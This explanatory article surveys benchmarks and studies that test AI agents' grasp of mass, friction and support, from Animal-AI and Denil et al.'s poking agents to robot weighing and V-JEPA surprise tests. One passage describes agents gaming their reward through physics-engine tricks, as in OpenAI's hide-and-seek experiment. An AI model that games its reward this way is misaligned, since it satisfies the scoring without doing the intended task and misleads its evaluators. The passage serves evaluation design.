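| Animal-AI | Steers a ball around a 3D room | The layout, the senses and the time allowed |
| PHYRE | Adds objects to a scene, then watches | How similar the test puzzles are to the training puzzles |
| I-PHYRE | Removes blocks at chosen moments | The order and timing that a solution requires |
| OPEn | Rolls around a 3D room | What the agent experiences before it has a goal |
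| Articulated Animal AI | Moves a body with limbs | How well the agent handles animal-style tasks with a more complex body |
| Kinetix | Operates motors and thrusters | The variety of shapes, joints and bodies |

PHYRE and I-PHYRE are well suited to questions about support, because the player often has to predict what will fall when an object is added or removed. In one PHYRE puzzle, the player has to roll a ball into a cup so that the cup tips off its perch and empties into another one below. PHYRE is less suited to finding out what something weighs, because the player acts only before the simulation starts and can't nudge an object, watch the result and choose again during the same run.

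In OPEn, the agent first interacts with objects without any reward, and researchers then measure how much this helps with later tasks. The agent can't learn habits that suit the test's reward in this first phase. A tester could do something similar in Animal-AI by removing the food and the time limit during the first part of training.

In Kinetix, an agent may control something like a car in one level and something like an arm in the next, so it can't rely on habits that suit only one body. But because so much changes between levels, it is harder than in a controlled experiment to tell why an agent failed. Designing levels by hand, which Kinetix also allows, helps with this. For testing mass and pushing, Animal-AI has the practical advantage of an existing task library, including more than 5,000 tasks on affordances.

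### What a ball cannot do

Beyret and colleagues deliberately gave their agent a simple body, a ball. An agent with complicated limbs might fail a test because it can't control them, and a ball avoids most of that problem. But it also rules out several good tests of physical understanding.

The agent can't lift a block to feel its weight, so there is no equivalent of the experiment in which infants held two cylinders and then watched them roll. It also can't stack blocks, so a tester can find out whether it will drive onto an unsteady plank or knock away a support, but not whether it can build something that stays up. From the floor it can push only at a height of half a unit, so it can't tip a tall block by pushing near the top. Limbs could make some of these tests possible, but the agent would first have to learn to walk.

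A simple body doesn't prevent odd solutions either. In the two-block trial, each block is 3.4 units wide and 2 units deep. If the agent hits the heavy block near a corner, the block may turn until its narrow side faces the front. Up to 2 units of the 4-unit gap would then be open, and the agent could slip past without moving the block out of the way. Making the block 3.4 units deep would prevent this, but its diagonal would then be 4.8 units, so it could jam in the gap.

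Some odd solutions depend on the physics engine. An engine calculates motion in small steps, and if two objects overlap after a step, it pushes them apart. A block squeezed into a corner can therefore shoot out faster than a real one would. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, agents in a simulated world of boxes, ramps and walls found several such tricks. Some hiders pushed ramps out of the play area, where the seekers couldn't use them. Some seekers climbed onto a box, held it and rode it across the floor, because the force that moved them still worked when they weren't touching the ground.

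An agent gets the same reward for a trick as for the intended solution, so the tester has to watch recordings of successful episodes as well as failed ones. The tricks that work may also change between versions of Animal-AI. Its changelog includes fixes for boxes that appeared at the wrong size and for agents that got stuck in the hollow box. Changes to the controls and graphics may affect how previously trained agents perform. A tester comparing two agents should therefore run both on the same version and report the version number with the scores.

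## Testing mass by finding the heavier block

A basic test of mass gives an agent several blocks that look the same and rewards it for finding the heaviest. The agent has to judge by how the blocks move when it pushes them, but this depends on friction as well as mass. The agent could therefore learn to find the block that is hardest to slide, which isn't always the heaviest.

### What a push reveals

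On a level floor, a block of mass *m* under a steady push *F* accelerates at

*a* = (*F* − *μmg*) / *m*

provided that the push is strong enough to overcome friction. As before, *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* the strength of gravity. Take a push of 10 newtons, a coefficient of 0.3 and a *g* of 9.8. Friction uses up 2.9 newtons of the push on a one-kilogram block, which accelerates at about 7.1 metres per second squared. On a two-kilogram block friction uses up 5.9 newtons, and what remains has twice the mass to move, so the acceleration is only about 2.1.

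If the light block has a rougher underside, with a friction coefficient of 0.81, friction cancels 7.9 newtons of the push and the block accelerates at about 2.1 metres per second squared, the same as the heavy one. An agent that pushes each block once with 10 newtons cannot tell them apart by their acceleration.

A second, harder push distinguishes the two blocks. At 15 newtons, the rough light block accelerates at about 7.1 m/s² and the heavy block at about 4.6 m/s². Friction is the same as before, so all of the extra 5 newtons goes into accelerating the block. Dividing this extra force by the extra acceleration gives a mass of 1 kg for the light block (5 ÷ 5) and 2 kg for the heavy one (5 ÷ 2.5).

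| Block | Mass | Friction coefficient | Acceleration at 10 newtons | Acceleration at 15 newtons | Slowing after the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, ordinary | 1 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| Light, rough | 1 | 0.81 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Heavy, ordinary | 2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

The last column shows another way to tell the blocks apart. Once the push ends, a sliding block slows down at *μg*, whatever its mass. From the same speed, the rough light block slides a little over a third as far as the heavy block. This is useful in the Animal-AI Environment, where the agent can't push harder but can stop and watch how far the block slides.

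The agent's body is a ball that has to accelerate along with the block it pushes, which reduces the difference between the two blocks' accelerations. If the ball has a mass of 1, as it did in the first version of Animal-AI, the 10-newton push accelerates the light block about 2.6 times as fast as the heavy one, instead of 3.4 times.

If every block in the arena has the same coefficient of friction, an agent can always find the heavier block by choosing the one that moves least, so no test there can show whether it distinguishes mass from friction. To test this, the experimenter has to vary mass and friction independently, so that some light blocks are rough and some heavy ones are smooth.

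### What a ramp reveals

On a slope at angle *θ*, gravity pulls a block downhill with a force of *mg* sin *θ*, and friction holds it back with *μmg* cos *θ*. Dividing the net force by the mass gives an acceleration of *g*(sin *θ* − *μ* cos *θ*), which doesn't depend on *m*. On a 20-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a light block and a heavy block both accelerate at about 0.6 m/s². With the same coefficient, neither slides on a slope of less than about 17 degrees. An agent that only watches blocks slide down a ramp can therefore learn how rough they are, but not which is heavier.

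In *PhyPush*, Fujii, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) measured the friction coefficients of some real objects by releasing each one on a tilted surface and timing its slide over a known distance. The calculation didn't require the object's mass.

Mass does make a visible difference when the sliding block hits something. Suppose a third block, with a mass of 1, sits at the bottom. If the collisions are equally springy, the heavy block knocks it away a third faster than the light one does, so the struck block slides nearly 1.8 times as far. The infant experiments with cylinders and a toy bug relied on the same effect.

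The force needed to push a block up the slope also depends on its mass, and equals *mg*(sin *θ* + *μ* cos *θ*). On the same 20-degree ramp, the light block needs about 6.1 newtons and the heavy one 12.2, so an agent that pushes with 10 newtons can get only the light block to the top. This makes a clear pass-or-fail test, although friction can still mislead, because a light block with a friction coefficient of about 0.96 would need as much force as the heavy one.

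### Learning to poke

Research on agents that learn to weigh objects by acting on them largely starts with *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Denil, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). In its "Which is Heavier" task, four blocks of the same size stand in a row, and each can move only up and down. The masses change from episode to episode, and a block's position or appearance gives no clue to its mass. At each step the agent either applies a fixed upward or downward force to one block or names one block as the heaviest, which ends the episode. It gets a positive reward for a correct answer and a negative reward for a wrong answer or for not answering within 100 steps.

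The agent therefore has to decide when it has enough information to answer. How long it should wait depends on how quickly the reward shrinks with delay. In some experiments, each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.95, so an answer ten steps later earned about 60% as much. In others the factor was 0.99, and the same delay reduced the reward by about 10%.

Denil and colleagues controlled the difficulty by varying the blocks' masses. In each episode the program picks one of the four blocks at random to be the "heavy" one. It draws each block's mass, a number between 0 and 1, from a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters. The heavy block's mass comes from Beta(*β*, 1), which favours values near 1, and the other three masses come from Beta(1, *β*), which favours values near 0. The program then scales all four masses to suit the agent's strength.

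With *β* = 10, the heavy block has an average mass of 0.91 and the others average 0.09, so the gap is usually obvious. With *β* = 3, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, and the distributions overlap enough that in about 12% of episodes one of the three "light" blocks is heavier than the "heavy" one. With *β* = 10, this happens in fewer than one episode in 50,000.

When Denil and colleagues used *β* = 10 and the factor of 0.95, agents learned to poke blocks until one responded like a heavy block and then name it immediately, which takes about two pokes on average. With *β* = 3, a fairly heavy block may not be the heaviest, and agents strongly tended to take at least four steps, enough to poke every block, before they answered.

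Individual agents also adjusted to each episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, which made agents more patient, an agent tended to poke the blocks for longer when the two heaviest were close in mass. Episode lengths varied a lot, but the trend was clear. A good experimenter would do the same, since small differences take more evidence to detect, but nobody had told the agents this or even that the blocks had mass.

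Some agents received the height of each block as a number, which Denil and colleagues call "features", and others received only an 84-by-84-pixel image. Both kinds learned the task, though not perfectly, and their success rates levelled off lower on the harder settings, where the heaviest block in some episodes is barely heavier than another. The published learning curves show only the better half of ten training runs for each setting, so they indicate what the method can achieve but not how reliably it does so.

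To test whether the agents' choice of pokes mattered, Denil and colleagues let trained agents decide when to answer and what to say, but replaced each poke with one at a random block. Episodes stayed about the same length, and accuracy fell at every difficulty, whether the agents saw features or pixels. The agents had evidently learned to choose informative pokes, though part of the drop may have occurred because random pokes put them in situations they had rarely met in training.

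These agents reach the second level of the ladder of evidence, finding out a property by acting, because there is no familiar cue they could be reacting to. But the rule "poke each block and name the one that moved least" would also do very well, because the force never varies and the blocks don't slide along a floor, so friction can't make a light block behave like a heavy one. The agents also had only one use for what they found out. Denil and colleagues say they did not address how an agent might use such a judgement to solve a new task, and they wonder whether an agent could learn to compare masses with a scale.

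In the other task, "Towers", the agent has to work out how many separate pieces a tower of five blocks contains. The program invisibly joins some of the blocks, so the agent has to knock the tower down and watch how it comes apart. Agents learned to do this almost perfectly, whether they pushed the blocks directly or hit them with a large ball.

Denil and colleagues then shortened the time between one agent's decisions from a tenth of a second to as little as a hundredth. Across most of that range, the agent took more steps and answered after about the same number of seconds, because it had learned to wait until it could see how many pieces there were. With the shorter intervals, an agent that had learned to answer after a fixed number of steps would have answered while the tower was still falling.

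### When heavier blocks push lighter ones

*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a block world in which a block can push only lighter ones. A learner can therefore find out which of two blocks is heavier by moving one into the other. The result depends only on which block is heavier, so the learner doesn't need to account for friction or measure force.

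The learners here are world models. Each one trains on what happens after various moves and then has to plan. Given a picture of a target arrangement, it predicts the result of every possible move and takes the one that seems to lead closest to the target. The study tried 11 combinations of model and training method. The best of them reached the following shares of targets five random moves away, compared with 1% or less for random moves.

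| What shows the weight | Three blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shade of one colour, darker being heavier | 68% | 5% |
| Shape and colour together | 73% | 78% |
| Colour alone, in no visible order | 8% | 4% |

Failure to work out the hidden weights is only one possible explanation for the bottom row. The actions are numbered by weight, so that the first always moves the heaviest block present, the second moves the next heaviest, and so on. A model that doesn't know the order of the weights also doesn't know which block its next action will move. The study gives this as a reason why the hidden version is so hard. The numbering also lets a model find the heaviest block without any collision, by seeing which block the first action moves.

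The weight is only partly hidden, because each colour keeps the same weight throughout. A model could memorise the order of the colours during training and would have to experiment only when it met a new one. The middle row is easier partly because its shapes also follow a fixed order. Hidden weight is also unlikely to explain all of the models' difficulty, since the top row shows that with five blocks they did almost as badly when the shade showed exactly how heavy each block was.

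One model predicted well but planned poorly. With three blocks and colour alone, its prediction for the next step was the closest match to the true outcome out of a large pool of alternatives 97% of the time. When planning, it reached only 37% of targets one move away and 4% of those five moves away. Researchers who test a world model's knowledge of mass should therefore test its choice of actions as well as its predictions.

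### Learning where to push

Some pushes reveal more about mass than others. Kumar, Ha and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Estimating Mass Distribution of Articulated Objects using Non-prehensile Manipulation*, using chains of two or three rigid links joined by hinges. A robot arm pushes the chain across a surface a few times, and the system then estimates each link's share of the total mass. The system observes the chain only before each push and after the chain comes to rest, so it can't measure acceleration.

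Asking for each link's share of the total mass avoids the problem of friction. If all the links rest on the same surface, the friction on each is proportional to its mass. A rougher surface raises the friction on all of them by the same factor, so the shares don't change. However, the method has to take the total mass as given.

The system has two neural networks with memory. One estimates the masses from the pushes so far, and the other chooses where to push next and how fast. The second network learns by reinforcement, with a reward that rises as the first network's estimate improves. Kumar and colleagues trained the two in alternation, because when either network improves, the other has to improve too.

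In simulation, well-chosen pushes cut the error in every condition. For two-link chains whose masses varied up to tenfold, the error fell from about 15% with random pushes to 6%. For three-link chains whose masses varied up to a hundredfold, it fell from 54% to 24%. Collecting twice as many random pushes for training made almost no difference, so the gain came from choosing more informative pushes rather than from having more data.

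Kumar and colleagues then used a real arm and two-link chains that looked identical but had weights inside, arranged in one of five ways. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The system identified the arrangement in 41% of trials with random pushes and in 81% with learned ones, after some further training on real pushes. The learned pushes tended to make the chain bend at its hinge. If the hinge doesn't bend, the chain slides as a single object and its motion reveals little about either link alone.

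An agent in a block arena faces a similar choice when two blocks touch. Pushing the nearer one will move both, so the agent has to separate them before comparing their masses. An agent that does this without training on touching blocks has learned something about how to gather evidence as well as how to interpret it. Kumar and colleagues' system couldn't be tested this way because it needed separate networks for each type of chain.

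### Robots that weigh by touch

Robots working on ordinary floors and tables can't assume that friction is constant, and several experiments from 2026 deal with the problem directly.

Fujii and colleagues estimate both mass and friction from a single push. A robot arm moves towards an object at a set speed and slows on contact. A network receives only the speed of the arm's tip over the next 0.6 seconds. This speed depends mainly on mass just after contact, while the object is gathering speed, and mainly on friction once the object slides steadily. Training penalizes estimates that don't fit Newton's second law and the usual formula for friction.

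The network trained on simulated blocks of up to two kilograms. On surfaces rougher than any in training, its average error on mass rose only slightly, from 0.024 to 0.034 on a normalised scale. This is good evidence that it had separated mass from friction. The error was much larger for unfamiliar masses, reaching 0.207 for blocks of two to three kilograms, more than eight times the error in the familiar range. A robot with force sensors and a simpler learning method had a similar error of 0.217 on unfamiliar masses.

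Fujii and colleagues also tested the network on 47 combinations of real objects and surfaces without retraining it. For comparison, they trained a version without the physics penalty, which tended to underestimate mass and overestimate friction. These two errors partly cancel in the product *μmg*.

*Nudge Before You Push* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains a similar mistake. Its example is a hypothetical patrol robot that finds a box in its path. The robot may push the box aside if the box has a mass of three kilograms or less. Otherwise, it has to go around the box or call for help. The robot first nudges the box with a touch-sensitive fingertip, and a neural network estimates the box's mass from the force over time.

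In simulation, the boxes weighed between 0.5 and 15 kilograms, and their mass was unrelated to their size, appearance or friction. After two nudges on neighbouring sides, the network's average error was about 0.65 kilograms. Li and colleagues calculated that an ideal estimator, given a box's exact resistance to sliding but not the roughness of the surfaces, would have an average error of at least 0.64 kilograms. A better network would therefore gain little from the same resistance reading, because most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about friction.

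A record of the whole nudge carries more information than its peak force alone. Li and colleagues compared a rule based on peak force with a network that uses the whole nudge. When both were set to let through about 3% of heavy boxes, the rule rejected 29% of the boxes that the robot could have pushed, while the network rejected 5.5%. Giving the rule the true friction coefficient hardly helped, probably because peak force also depends on how fast the fingertip hits the box.

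On real floors, the confusion between mass and friction was easy to see. The robot nudged two identical-looking boxes of 1.47 and 5.30 kilograms, on carpet and on a plastic sheet, and used a fixed force threshold to decide whether it could push each one. It was right in 15 of 20 trials. In the other five, it accepted the heavy box twice on the plastic and rejected the light box three times on the carpet, as one would expect if low friction made the heavy box seem light and high friction made the light box seem heavy. With a separate threshold for each floor, chosen afterwards, 19 of the 20 decisions would have been right. In other recordings, a 1.76-kilogram box resisted more on average than a 2.46-kilogram one.

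A bad sensor can make an agent seem not to understand mass. Li and colleagues first tried a fingertip with a camera behind soft gel. Its force readings correlated only weakly with mass (0.25) across objects of 0.74 to 12.96 kilograms, and thresholds based on them were usually wrong. The correlation was 0.95 with a magnetic fingertip. Before concluding that an agent can't judge weight, an experimenter should check that its sensor gives different readings for a light block and a heavy one.

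Relying on remembered weights can also cause errors. In a simulated patrol, the robot saved time by storing its estimate for each box and reusing it on later rounds. But if it never noticed when someone swapped one box for another, the share of heavy boxes it wrongly judged fit to push rose from 3.3% to 16.9%. An agent that has learned a particular block's weight could make the same mistake in a test where a familiar light block becomes heavy. In both cases, the remedy is to push the object again when there is reason to doubt the earlier estimate.

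### Deciding what to weigh

In all of these tests, the agent's reward or programming makes finding out weight the goal, whereas in everyday life a person first has to realise that weight matters.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCaP*, tested this with four drink cans, two sealed and two open with straws in them. One of the four was empty. In their system, a language model writes short programs for a robot arm. One function the programs can use lifts an object 15 centimetres and works out its mass from the extra effort in the arm's joints. The complete system weighed two cans on average before it picked the empty one, since a sealed can is unlikely to be empty. A version without the parts that plan the exploration weighed all four.

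Lin and colleagues repeated the task in simulation with four cups that looked alike, one empty and three full, and the system succeeded in 78% of trials. Three generalist robot policies, which are controllers trained on many tasks to turn images and instructions into movements, succeeded in 0%, 4% and 23%. A robot that chose a cup at random and handled it perfectly would succeed in 25%, so these scores are no evidence that the policies used weight to choose a cup.

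Lin and colleagues measured whether a system can choose when to weigh, what to weigh and when to stop. The 78% isn't evidence that the system learned about mass from experience, because engineers wrote the weighing function, and in the simulated version the program supplied the true mass after a proper lift. A learning agent in a block arena needs to be able to make those choices and also to interpret a push.

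*EXCALIBUR*, a benchmark by Zhu, Kapoor and colleagues, makes the exploration even more open. An agent spends 2,500 steps in a simulated house, where it can choose how much force to use when picking things up, before it sees the 20 questions it has to answer. About 31% of the benchmark's questions involve comparing weights, for instance whether a room contains a pot that is lighter than the laptop. Zhu and colleagues varied each portable object's weight between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal value to make guessing from general knowledge less effective. After answering, the agent can go back into the house, now knowing the questions, and then answer again.

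The best agent answered 59% of questions correctly after exploring and 63% after returning. A model given only the text of the questions got 54%. In a separate set of hand-designed houses, people using virtual-reality headsets went from 64% to 87% when they returned, while the best agent went from 54% to 56%. The people evidently used the second visit to look for what they had missed. These scores also cover questions about colour, material and size, so they don't show how well the agents judged weight. But agents that had tested weights thoroughly would probably have beaten the text-only model by more than a few points.

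### Watching instead of pushing

A system that can't act may still infer mass from video. Denil and colleagues describe an early example, a 2015 program called Galileo, which analyzed videos of blocks sliding down slopes and hitting other blocks. It tried different masses and friction coefficients in a physics simulator until the simulated paths matched the real ones. Its designers then trained a neural network to estimate the same quantities from a video's first frame. In a successor, Physics 101, a neural network with the relevant physical laws built in learned to predict the objects' tracked motion and, in doing so, inferred their physical properties.

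The slide reveals the friction, for the reason given above, and the collision reveals how the two masses compare. Guessing from the first frame works only if things that look alike weigh about the same. Denil and colleagues point out that a sack of rocks and a sack of tennis balls may look identical.

Even a perfect observer of such videos could find only the ratio between the masses, because the blocks would slide and collide in the same way if both were twice as heavy. An agent that pushes the blocks also knows how hard it pushed, so it can measure each block against its own strength. The ratio is enough to choose the heavier of two blocks, but to judge whether it can move a single block, the agent needs to compare the block's resistance with its own push.

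In simulation, Li and colleagues trained one version of their network on camera images of the nudge and another on the fingertip's readings, which allows a rough comparison of watching and feeling. After one nudge, the average error was 0.96 kilograms with the camera, 0.76 with touch and 0.73 with both. Watching the nudge was thus nearly as informative as feeling it, but the robot still had to touch the box. A picture of a box at rest would not have helped, because a box's appearance was unrelated to its mass.

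An Animal-AI arena can test whether the same agent can find the heavier of two blocks by watching and by pushing. In one set of trials, the tester freezes the agent at the start while identical balls roll into two blocks that look identical, then lets it choose a block for a task that needs the heavier one. In the other set, no balls roll and the agent has to push the blocks itself. An agent that succeeds only when it pushes may just have learned how heavy blocks respond to its own pushes. If an agent trained only by pushing also chooses correctly after watching, it has connected what it learned from its own pushes with how blocks move when other objects hit them.

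## Testing support: what holds an object up

An object's weight affects both how it moves when pushed and what it can hold in place. A block that sticks far out over a table edge may stay there only because something heavy sits on its other end. An agent that can tell which of two blocks is heavier could therefore predict whether such an arrangement will stand, if it also knows how support works.

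### The centre-of-mass rule

An object at rest stays up when its centre of mass lies above its base of support. The base is the area a rubber band would enclose if it were stretched around all the points where the object touches whatever is under it, so a chair's base includes the floor between its legs. When a block sticks out over the edge of a table, its base is the part of its underside that rests on the table. The rule applies to stiff objects that aren't being pushed, shaken or held down by glue.

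Take an evenly filled block with a length of 1 and a mass of 1, which overhangs the table by 0.7. Its centre of mass is halfway along, 0.2 beyond the edge, so on its own it tips. Now place a small counterweight of mass *m* on top, with its centre 0.15 inside the edge. The joint centre of mass is the average of the two positions, weighted by mass. If distances beyond the edge are positive and distances inside it negative, the joint centre is at

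*x* = (1 × 0.2 − *m* × 0.15) / (1 + *m*)

With a counterweight of mass 2, *x* is about −0.03, just inside the edge, and the block stays up. With mass 1, *x* is about +0.03, just outside the edge, and the block tips. If the counterweights look alike, as the light and heavy blocks did in earlier versions of the Animal-AI Environment, a picture of the arrangement doesn't show whether the block will tip.

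The largest safe overhang is 0.5 with no counterweight, 0.65 with the light one and 0.8 with the heavy one. A learner that judges support only by how much of the block rests on the table, as infants do for part of their first year, would give the same limit in all three cases.

In a stack, the rule has to hold at every level. Suppose two equal blocks of length 1 form a staircase, with the lower one sticking out 0.4 over the table edge and the upper one sticking out 0.4 past the lower. Each has 60% of its base supported and would pass if checked alone. But the lower block's centre is 0.1 inside the table edge and the upper block's is 0.3 outside it, so their joint centre is 0.1 outside and the pair falls.

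An experimenter could turn the counterweight example into a task for an agent. A light and a heavy counterweight sit side by side on the overhanging block, both 0.15 inside the edge, and a very light piece of food sits on the far end. The agent starts on a ledge level with the top of the block. If it pushes off the heavy counterweight, the block tips and the food comes down. If it pushes off the light one, the block stays in place. The experimenter would record which counterweight the agent pushes off first, after any small nudges it makes to compare them.

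### Knocking a support away

The Animal-AI Testbed, a set of 900 tasks modelled on animal experiments, already includes some simpler tasks of this sort. One of its ten levels is Spatial Reasoning and Support. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* describes some tasks in this level where food sits out of reach on a ledge or a pillar, and the agent has to push a movable block to knock the food down.

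An agent that gets food down by hitting the pillar under it may understand that the pillar holds the food up, or it may just be driving at any food it sees. A tester can distinguish the two by placing the movable support away from the food. For example, a long shelf could rest on a fixed wall at its left end and on a movable block at its right end, with a ball of food on the left. An agent that drives at the food would run into the wall, while one that pushes out the block would make the shelf slope and the food roll down to it.

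The level's overall score doesn't measure support alone, because other tasks in the level require the agent to infer where food is hidden by ruling out other places. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020), which first described the Testbed, groups the tasks differently and has a narrower category called "support and gravity". This category draws on experiments in which an animal sees food fall and has to work out where it ends up. Animals often search directly below where the food dropped, even when a sloping pipe has carried it sideways.

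Even this category's results need careful interpretation. The best competition entry passed 12 of the 27 tests, but a hand-coded program that only steered towards food-coloured pixels passed 11. Many trained agents did worse than the program because they did not recognise food in the top half of their view, probably as a result of training mostly with food on the ground. A tester should therefore first check that an agent will go up a ramp to get food it sees above it.

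### Building something that stays up

Knocking down a structure is easier than building one, because most random pushes make a structure less stable, while a builder has to find one of the few arrangements that will stand.

In some construction tasks, the agent copies a target structure. In *Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception* (2019), the agent receives a picture of the target and then a series of blocks, each of which appears at a random point along the top of the scene. The agent must lower each block without hitting the existing structure and place it so that nothing collapses. Because the picture shows where the blocks should go, an agent could do quite well by matching shapes, as long as it chose a sensible order and a gentle approach.

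Other tasks specify only what the structure has to do. The agents in *Structured agents for physical construction* (2019) stack blocks around obstacles to connect targets to the ground, or build a shelter that would keep certain blocks dry in the rain. Many structures could meet these goals, and the agent has to choose one that stands.

Bridge building is a clear test of support. In *Learning to Design and Construct Bridge without Blueprint* (2021), an agent has to join two cliffs with blocks. It chooses a block and a position, and the simulator moves the block there instantly, then runs until everything has settled, so clumsy handling can't explain a collapse. The agent starts with no rules of physics, but it can learn from what falls. It earns reward for partial and complete bridges, and more for a smooth surface and for using few blocks.

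The agent in *Learning Design and Construction with Varying-Sized Materials via Prioritized Memory Resets* (2022) earns 0.1 for each of an episode's 30 steps in which a complete bridge is standing, and nothing otherwise. Some of its blocks are exactly as long as the cliffs are high, so they can stand on end as pillars level with the cliff tops. The others range from 0.5 to 1.25 times that length. The agent observes every block's position, orientation, velocity and size, but not its mass. To test whether the agent could use weight in building, an experimenter would have to vary the blocks' masses independently of their lengths and let the agent discover the masses itself.

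Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2025), in *BuilderBench*, set harder problems for a simulated robot arm with a gripper. Their benchmark has 51 target structures made of cubes, and several of them depend on a single insight about support:

- The T-block has one cube at the bottom and two side by side on top. The obvious arrangement fails because the centre of each upper cube lies exactly above an edge of the lower one. If the builder turns the lower cube by 45 degrees, its corners reach about 0.71 of a cube's width from the middle instead of 0.5, and both upper cubes stay up.
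- The leaning tower has seven cubes, and two more lie on the floor nearby. The builder has to hold up each overhanging cube with a temporary scaffold, add counterweights, and only then take the scaffold away.
- In the overhang task, the target gives positions for three cubes, but the builder needs all five. It has to work out for itself where the other two must go to keep the structure from tipping.

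Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which controlled the arm using written commands for actions such as picking up a cube and placing it at a chosen angle. Some of these agents had three attempts at each task and kept notes on what had gone wrong. The note-keeping agents averaged over 90% on the easy tasks, most of which only require placing cubes one after another. The best agent solved two of the 27 hard tasks. These models are no longer the strongest available, and each result comes from a single run, so the scores are a rough guide to what language models could do at the time.

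How the agents failed is more informative than their scores. On the T-block, the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 put the same cube in the same unstable place three times during its first attempt. By the third attempt it was holding one of the upper cubes in place with the gripper, and it concluded in its notes that no one could place more than two of the three cubes. It had listed "wedging" and "angling" as possible solutions but dismissed them as unlikely. The idea it needed was among these, and it could have tested it with one command to turn a cube. Ghugare and colleagues found this reluctance to experiment in most tasks where the obvious approach fails.

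The repeated collapse did not lead the model to look for a wider base. A failure like this doesn't prove that the model lacks the centre-of-mass rule, since it might state the rule correctly if asked.

### Judging whether a tower will fall

A much simpler test is to show a system a tower and ask whether it will fall. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) asked people to rate how likely towers of ten blocks were to fall. The researchers then ran each tower through a physics engine many times, shifting the blocks slightly at random on each run because people can't see exactly where every block is. The average share of blocks that fell had a correlation of about 0.9 with people's ratings.

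This account also explains some of people's mistakes. Someone who sees the overhang in the counterweight example as 0.64 instead of 0.7 will wrongly expect the light counterweight to hold. A tower that only just balances will fall in many of the shifted runs, so the model and the participants both rate it as shaky even though it would stand.

In *Learning physical intuition of block towers by example*, Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) trained a neural network without a physics engine, using pictures of small simulated towers and the outcome for each one. The network then judged whether real wooden towers in photographs would fall. It was right roughly two-thirds of the time, about as often as people were. This is well above chance, but it doesn't show whether the network had learned anything like the centre-of-mass rule or only which shapes tend to fall.

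Matching human accuracy is also a modest standard on this task. In *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025), people judged whether simulated towers of two to four blocks would stand, and were right 63.5% of the time. Training a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) on these answers made it considerably better at predicting which towers would actually stand, including towers taller than any in its training. Its accuracy fell as towers grew taller, and so did the accuracy of a model trained on the true outcomes. A learner with the exact rule and a clear view could apply the rule level by level, so this decline suggests that the models relied on something less general or could not locate the blocks precisely enough.

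Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, show how easily a judging test can have a shortcut. Their simulated towers are columns of two to four equal-sized cubes, perfectly aligned except for the top one, which is off to one side. The answer depends only on whether the top cube's centre is above the cube below, and a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to tell. After training, a vision-language model judged new towers of this kind with 94% to 97% accuracy, but it was correct on only 59% or 60% of 100 photographs from Lerer and colleagues' set, below the human average.

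A better set of towers would include cases where visible cues suggest the wrong outcome. The staircase of two blocks is one such case, because each block looks well supported. Pairs of towers that look identical but have different counterweights are another, provided the system can find out the weights first.

### Measuring surprise at missing support

A surprise score, comparable to looking time in infant studies, can test whether a video model predicts that unsupported objects will fall. An impossible clip for this test might show a block that hangs in the air after losing its support.

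V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, is the main example. In training, it sees videos with large parts blanked out and learns to predict what is missing. It predicts a compressed description of the missing part, in the form of a list of numbers, instead of the pixels themselves. In a test, it sees the first few frames of a short window and predicts the description of the rest. The surprise at that moment is the total difference between the predicted numbers *p* and the actual numbers *a*:

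*S* = |*p*₁ − *a*₁| + |*p*₂ − *a*₂| + …

The tester moves the window along each clip, averages the results, and takes the clip with the higher average as the model's answer for which one is impossible. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For a single clip, the highest value works better than the average, because a cluttered scene is hard to predict throughout, whether or not anything impossible happens.

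*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests V-JEPA on sets of video clips, including sets about support and gravity. A support clip might show an object being pushed off a platform, and a gravity clip might show an object being dropped in mid-air. The paper compares five trained models with 20 untrained networks of the same design.

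| Clips | Trained V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Support, in the simulated set GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity, in GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Gravity, in the filmed set InfLevel | No significant gain over untrained networks | – |

The support score is impressive, but untrained networks scored 58%, so something other than physics distinguishes some of the pairs. Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of frames the model saw before predicting to maximise its score on each property. Their figures therefore reflect favourable settings, though they report that using a single fixed setting made only a minor difference for V-JEPA. The InfLevel result may be due more to poor memory than to a poor grasp of physics. Judging those gravity clips requires having seen an earlier scene that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds at a time.

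These clips also test only the fairly basic expectation that things fall when nothing is under them. Infants expect this months before they take into account how much of a box rests on a platform. A score of 98% on them is no evidence that V-JEPA would expect the block with the light counterweight to tip.

An alternative explanation for such scores is that impossible events often involve unusual movement. An object that jumps from one place to another breaks the laws of physics, but it also moves in a way that natural videos almost never show. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tried to separate the two explanations by altering clips. If a clip of a falling ball is mirrored left to right, the event is still possible. If the clip is turned upside down, the ball falls upwards, and if it is played backwards, the ball rises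 from the floor by itself. All three changes preserve the basic statistics of motion.

On the GRASP clips, V-JEPA's surprise rose for the upside-down and backward versions but not for the mirrored ones, as it should if the model expects things to fall down. On clips from an older benchmark, IntPhys, surprise rose only for the mirrored versions. The GRASP result strengthens the case that V-JEPA has learned something about gravity, but the IntPhys result suggests that what it learned depends on how the scene looks, which would be odd if it had learned a general expectation that unsupported things fall.

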